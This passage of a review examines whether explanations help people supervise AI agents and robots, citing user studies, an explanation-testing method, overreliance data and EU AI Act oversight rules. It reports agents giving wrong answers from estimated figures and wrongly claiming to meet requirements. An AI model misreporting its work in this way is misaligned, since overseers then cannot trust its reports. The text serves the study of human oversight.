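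Some participants said that the text explained why the agent acted as it did, whereas they had to interpret the videos themselves. One thought the text revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", but the language model had no access to the agent's code. It had described a pattern in 50 runs, and the participant mistook this description for an account of how the agent worked.

### Testing claims before the user reads them

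If users can't be expected to catch inventions, a program can look for them first. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, do this for agents that play Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. A language model drafts an explanation using several tools, including saliency-style scores and summaries of important moments. The system then does the following:

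1. It splits the draft into separate claims, such as that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted to gather iron.
2. For each doubtful claim, it chooses a change to the game that should affect the agent's action if the claim is true, such as removing the iron.
3. It runs the agent's policy on the changed game.
4. It keeps claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and leaves out or hedges the ones it couldn't settle.

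To evaluate the explanations, the researchers had the same language model use each one to make five predictions about what the agent would do in altered situations. They then ran the policy to see which predictions came true. They used three agents with different priorities, so general knowledge of the game was not enough to predict what a particular agent would do. One looked for diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. The language model also rated how well each explanation read, on a scale from 0 to 1.

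| Method | Share of predictions that came true | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, after reconsidering its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, after testing its claims | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The wording was almost perfect whether or not the explanation helped with prediction. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft hardly helped, so the improvement came from running the policy. Even after the tests, more than half of the predictions were wrong. The language model may have drawn poor predictions from true statements, so this doesn't mean that half of the statements were false.

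The tests made the system process about 2.6 times as much text per question. They also require a copy of the agent that can run in altered situations. This is easy in a game and possible for Fetch with a good simulator, but harder for an agent whose actions depend on live websites or other people's replies. Kim and colleagues used no human participants, so it is not yet known whether the tested explanations help people predict the agents better.

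### Feeling informed and choosing the right fix

Many newer user studies measure only how informed people feel. Truss and colleagues showed 128 people charts that explained the predictions of various models, with and without text written by a language model. On five-point scales, the text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 and of their trust by 0.26. Ratings rose most among people with the least experience of such charts. The researchers did not test whether people understood the charts correctly. Some charts explained a single prediction and others a model's overall behaviour, but none explained an agent's actions.

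Young and colleagues tested their robot guide dog on two people who were blind or visually impaired and ten others who wore eye masks. Messages that mentioned both obstacles and upcoming turns generally received the highest ratings, provided they didn't come too often. People who were more satisfied with the explanations also trusted the robot more, but the questionnaires couldn't show whether they trusted it when they should have.

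*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) found that, compared with a dashboard of charts, a chat interface improved people's understanding of an AI system and increased their trust in it. But people relied too much on the system with either interface, and more so when a language model ran the conversation. The researchers suspect that both interfaces gave people the illusion that they understood the system in depth.

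A stricter approach is to judge an explanation by what people do with it. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) applies this to route directions, which it scores by simulating a traveller who knows only part of the map and tries to follow them. People with high-scoring directions took shorter routes than people with none, and rated these directions more helpful. But some terse directions that mentioned landmarks worked well for the simulated traveller even though people found them uninformative.

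For people supervising robots, the most relevant decision is often how to help a robot that has failed. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) compared two kinds of explanation for people without expertise, using a robot that picks up and places objects. One kind described only the failed action, and the other added the relevant context. For Fetch, the first would be "I couldn't pick up the block" and the second "I couldn't pick up the block because it is out of reach". People who received the context were significantly better at choosing the right fix than either those who heard only about the action or those who received no explanation.

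The explanations in that study were ready-made. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) tested whether a trained network could write them, with 12 to 15 people in each group. People were about as good at finding the right fix with the network's explanations as with hand-scripted ones. Only the scripted explanations led to a significant improvement over no explanation, though the network's narrowly missed the threshold for significance. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of explanation.

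## Whether explanations make supervision better

An explanation improves supervision if it helps the supervisor allow sound actions and stop bad ones before they do damage, without taking more attention than the work justifies. When a robot has already failed, its supervisor knows where to look. Most supervision is harder, because the supervisor has to find the few bad actions among many sound ones.

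Many studies measure trust instead, usually with a questionnaire. Trust is an attitude towards the agent, whereas reliance is accepting what it proposes, which is warranted only when the proposal is sound. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes overreliance, which is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, from underreliance, which is rejecting the output when it is right.

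### A hundred proposed actions

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them bad, and explanations make its supervisor readier to approve everything:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good actions approved | 80 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
| Bad actions approved | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Right decisions | 86 | 89 |

With explanations, supervisors blocked six fewer good actions but let three more bad ones through. A study that reported only the last row would hide this tradeoff and make the explanations look like a success. They are worth having only if a bad action does less than twice as much harm as blocking a good one. For a coding agent, blocking a good edit may waste a minute, while a bad edit may take a day to repair.

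The supervisor was also worse at telling good actions from bad when she had explanations. Without them, she approved 89 per cent of the good actions and 40 per cent of the bad, a gap of 49 percentage points. With them, she approved 96 per cent of the good and 70 per cent of the bad, a gap of 26 points. Someone who approved everything unread would catch none of the bad actions but would still make 90 right decisions, more than in either column.

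### Advice on single decisions

In an influential experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people tasks from three datasets and help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The similar accuracy matters because if the system were much better than the people, anyone who simply agreed with it would score higher, so explanations that encouraged agreement would look useful. People and the system did better together than either did alone, but explanations didn't add to the improvement. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

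Vasconcelos and colleagues think that results like this depend on how much work an explanation saves. When an AI system answers a question about a passage, checking its written explanation can take as much effort as reading the passage. Adding up an AI system's calorie estimates for each ingredient in a photo is about as hard as guessing the total. If checking the explanation is no easier than doing the task, people may reasonably skip both and accept the AI's answer.

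In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted the system's wrong answers. On hard mazes, where finding the exit unaided took much more effort, people who received explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who received only the answer. Explanations that were easier to check reduced this overreliance further, and so did paying people more for being right.

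By this reasoning, a causal link is a promising kind of explanation. Finding a plan for the Fetch robot requires searching, but anyone who can read the model can quickly check that the robot's hand must be tucked before it can move. A long chain of thought is less promising, because reading it closely may take as long as doing the work.

Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see an explanation. In an earlier experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, such measures reduced overreliance on wrong advice, but participants also rejected more of the right advice. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for companies that want satisfied users.

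*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI systems did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. The review covers such teams in general, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of explanations.

In the calorie, reading and maze tasks, people judge one answer at a time, and a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next. An agent's supervisor, by contrast, first has to notice that there is something to decide. An early mistake can make every later step look sensible, and a long run of good actions gives her a reason to stop checking. But checking a long run unaided is so laborious that a good explanation could save far more effort than in a maze. Studies of single decisions can't show which effect is larger.

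### Checking a finished run

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its actions with reasons, summaries and screenshots. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent several tasks, such as calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

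The list of actions was too long to read comfortably, so the researchers tried three shorter displays in a second study. People saw finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct:

| Display | Wrong answers that people judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 390 seconds |
| Short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 390 seconds |
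| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds |

Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison between them is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable or that they would have done the same. The flowchart showed how each step led to the next, which is much of what an explanation of a plan should do. But a sensible plan can still fail because the agent misread one page, and a display of the plan can hide that mistake. People also disliked having no view of the process, and they went back to the full list of actions more often when using the checklist.

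For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the list of actions and tested it on 12 new people. Each person judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. The averages in the study imply the following counts:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
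| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the new display than with the old one. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old display. They found errors faster with the new display, though with so few people this could be chance. When they missed an error, they felt more confident, much like the people who misjudged Ms. Pacman's goals from saliency maps.

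The ticks on the checklist may be partly to blame. The researchers made the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, a green tick appeared beside it. The study may also understate how much a better display can help, because participants could use the browser freely and many redid the task, which they might not do at work.

### Stepping in while the agent works

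A supervisor who watches a run can prevent damage as well as discover it. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies by having 48 people supervise agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved.

Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies built around a plan, but these strategies didn't improve people's success at intervening nearly as much once such an action was visible. This is a good argument for the effort developers already put into plans, and for the limits that Dhanorkar and colleagues found some of them set on their agents in advance.

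Chen and colleagues also found that having the controls wasn't enough, because people had to recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement. Suppose Fetch's supervisor has a stop button and a screen that reads "moving to location 2". If the robot sets off with its arm out, nothing on the screen gives her a reason to press it. A message that the arm is still out would help only if it arrived before the robot toppled and she knew why it mattered.

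Supervisors find it especially hard to recognise trouble when everything seems to have worked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, failed the automatic checks in another third, and in the rest contained a defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

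People found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a slightly better guide to whether they had fixed a defect. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed another, thoroughness ratings were on average 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed.

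They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code. But they also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect, 62 per cent compared with 43, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A company that judged its supervisors by their clicks and keystrokes would not count that time.

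Visible failures made people more careful, but apparently not for long. When a silent defect came straight after a task that had failed the checks, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The groups had only 12 and 6 people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The experiment didn't vary the explanations, although participants could ask the agent questions at any time. Its results suggest that explanations given only on request are of limited use, since a supervisor who sees nothing wrong has little reason to ask for one. Feedback may work better. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first half to 51 per cent in the second. Practice could also explain some of the increase, and participants' confidence hardly changed.

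Skill at the task also mattered. Beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. The gap between skill levels is evidence against the idea that clear language alone can equip an untrained supervisor, at least when only a trained person would recognise the faults in the work.

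### The price of attention

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they paid more or less attention depending on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time available. Several often skipped the reasoning that agents displayed because there was too much of it or it took too long to read.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats supervision of many agents as a problem of deciding where scarce attention should go. A rule for calling in a human has to weigh the delay and distraction against the risk of letting the agent continue. A simple version of this calculation is

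benefit of a check = p · q · L − c

Here p is the chance that the action is bad, q is the chance that the supervisor would catch it, L is the time needed to repair the damage, and c is the time the check takes. Suppose one action in 50 is bad, the supervisor catches half of the bad actions, and the damage from a bad action takes 600 minutes to repair. A check then saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 600 = 6 minutes on average, so a check that takes 10 minutes isn't worth doing.

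If an explanation cuts the check to 3 minutes, the check becomes worthwhile, with a net saving of 3 minutes. But if the explanation is also so reassuring that the supervisor catches only a fifth of the bad actions, the check takes 3 minutes and saves only 2.4, so she would do better to skip it. The formula leaves out the harm of blocking good actions, which would make a careless check look even worse.

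Explaining every action in full is therefore wasteful when most actions are harmless. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only about one tool call in 310, or roughly one every five sessions, matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a whole folder. A supervisor would have time to read a careful explanation of each of these, but she would still miss harm from ordinary-looking actions. Every silent defect in the Python experiment came from an ordinary edit.

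Short experiments can't show how months of supervising affect people. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in the 1980s that automation takes away the routine practice people need to step in when it fails. One of the regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment complained that having AI generate everything was making their coding skills rusty.

A primer from the Social Science Research Council, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, concludes that supervisors must know what the system can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have real control over it, and be able to step in before a small error spreads. Explanations can help supervisors understand the system and see what it is doing, but they can't provide a working stop button or the time to use it. The primer also argues that oversight shouldn't be left to each user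 alone.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to sort job applications. An agent that edits ordinary software would usually fall outside these rules. Three of the Act's articles bear on explanations:

| Article | Main requirement | For whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
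| 13 | A system transparent enough to interpret and use properly, with clear instructions | The organisation that uses the system (the deployer) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively | The people who oversee it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | An explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | The person whom the decision affects | 2 August 2026 |

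None of them requires an explanation of each action. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover a system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 14 requires the provider to enable supervisors, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to monitor the system, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it safely, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

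Article 14 requires effective oversight, so outcomes like those in the table of 100 actions are a better measure of compliance than a questionnaire about trust. A provider could perhaps meet the requirement with good instructions, readable logs and a stop button. A display that made supervisors more confident but no better at catching errors would be a weak argument for compliance.

Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. They will apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in certain products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Systems on the market before those dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly,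 but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 because the Omnibus left the Act's general start date unchanged (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). It gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant could ask what part the system played and what the decision was mainly based on. The article doesn't entitle the applicant to an account of every search and comparison an agent made, and it gives the agent's supervisor no right to an explanation.

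It is also unclear how much force the right has before December 2027, because the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, the right will probably have limited practical effect in any case, because it covers only high-risk systems and the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already contains a similar right.

The Omnibus also softened a duty that affects supervisors without technical training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough for their work, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding.
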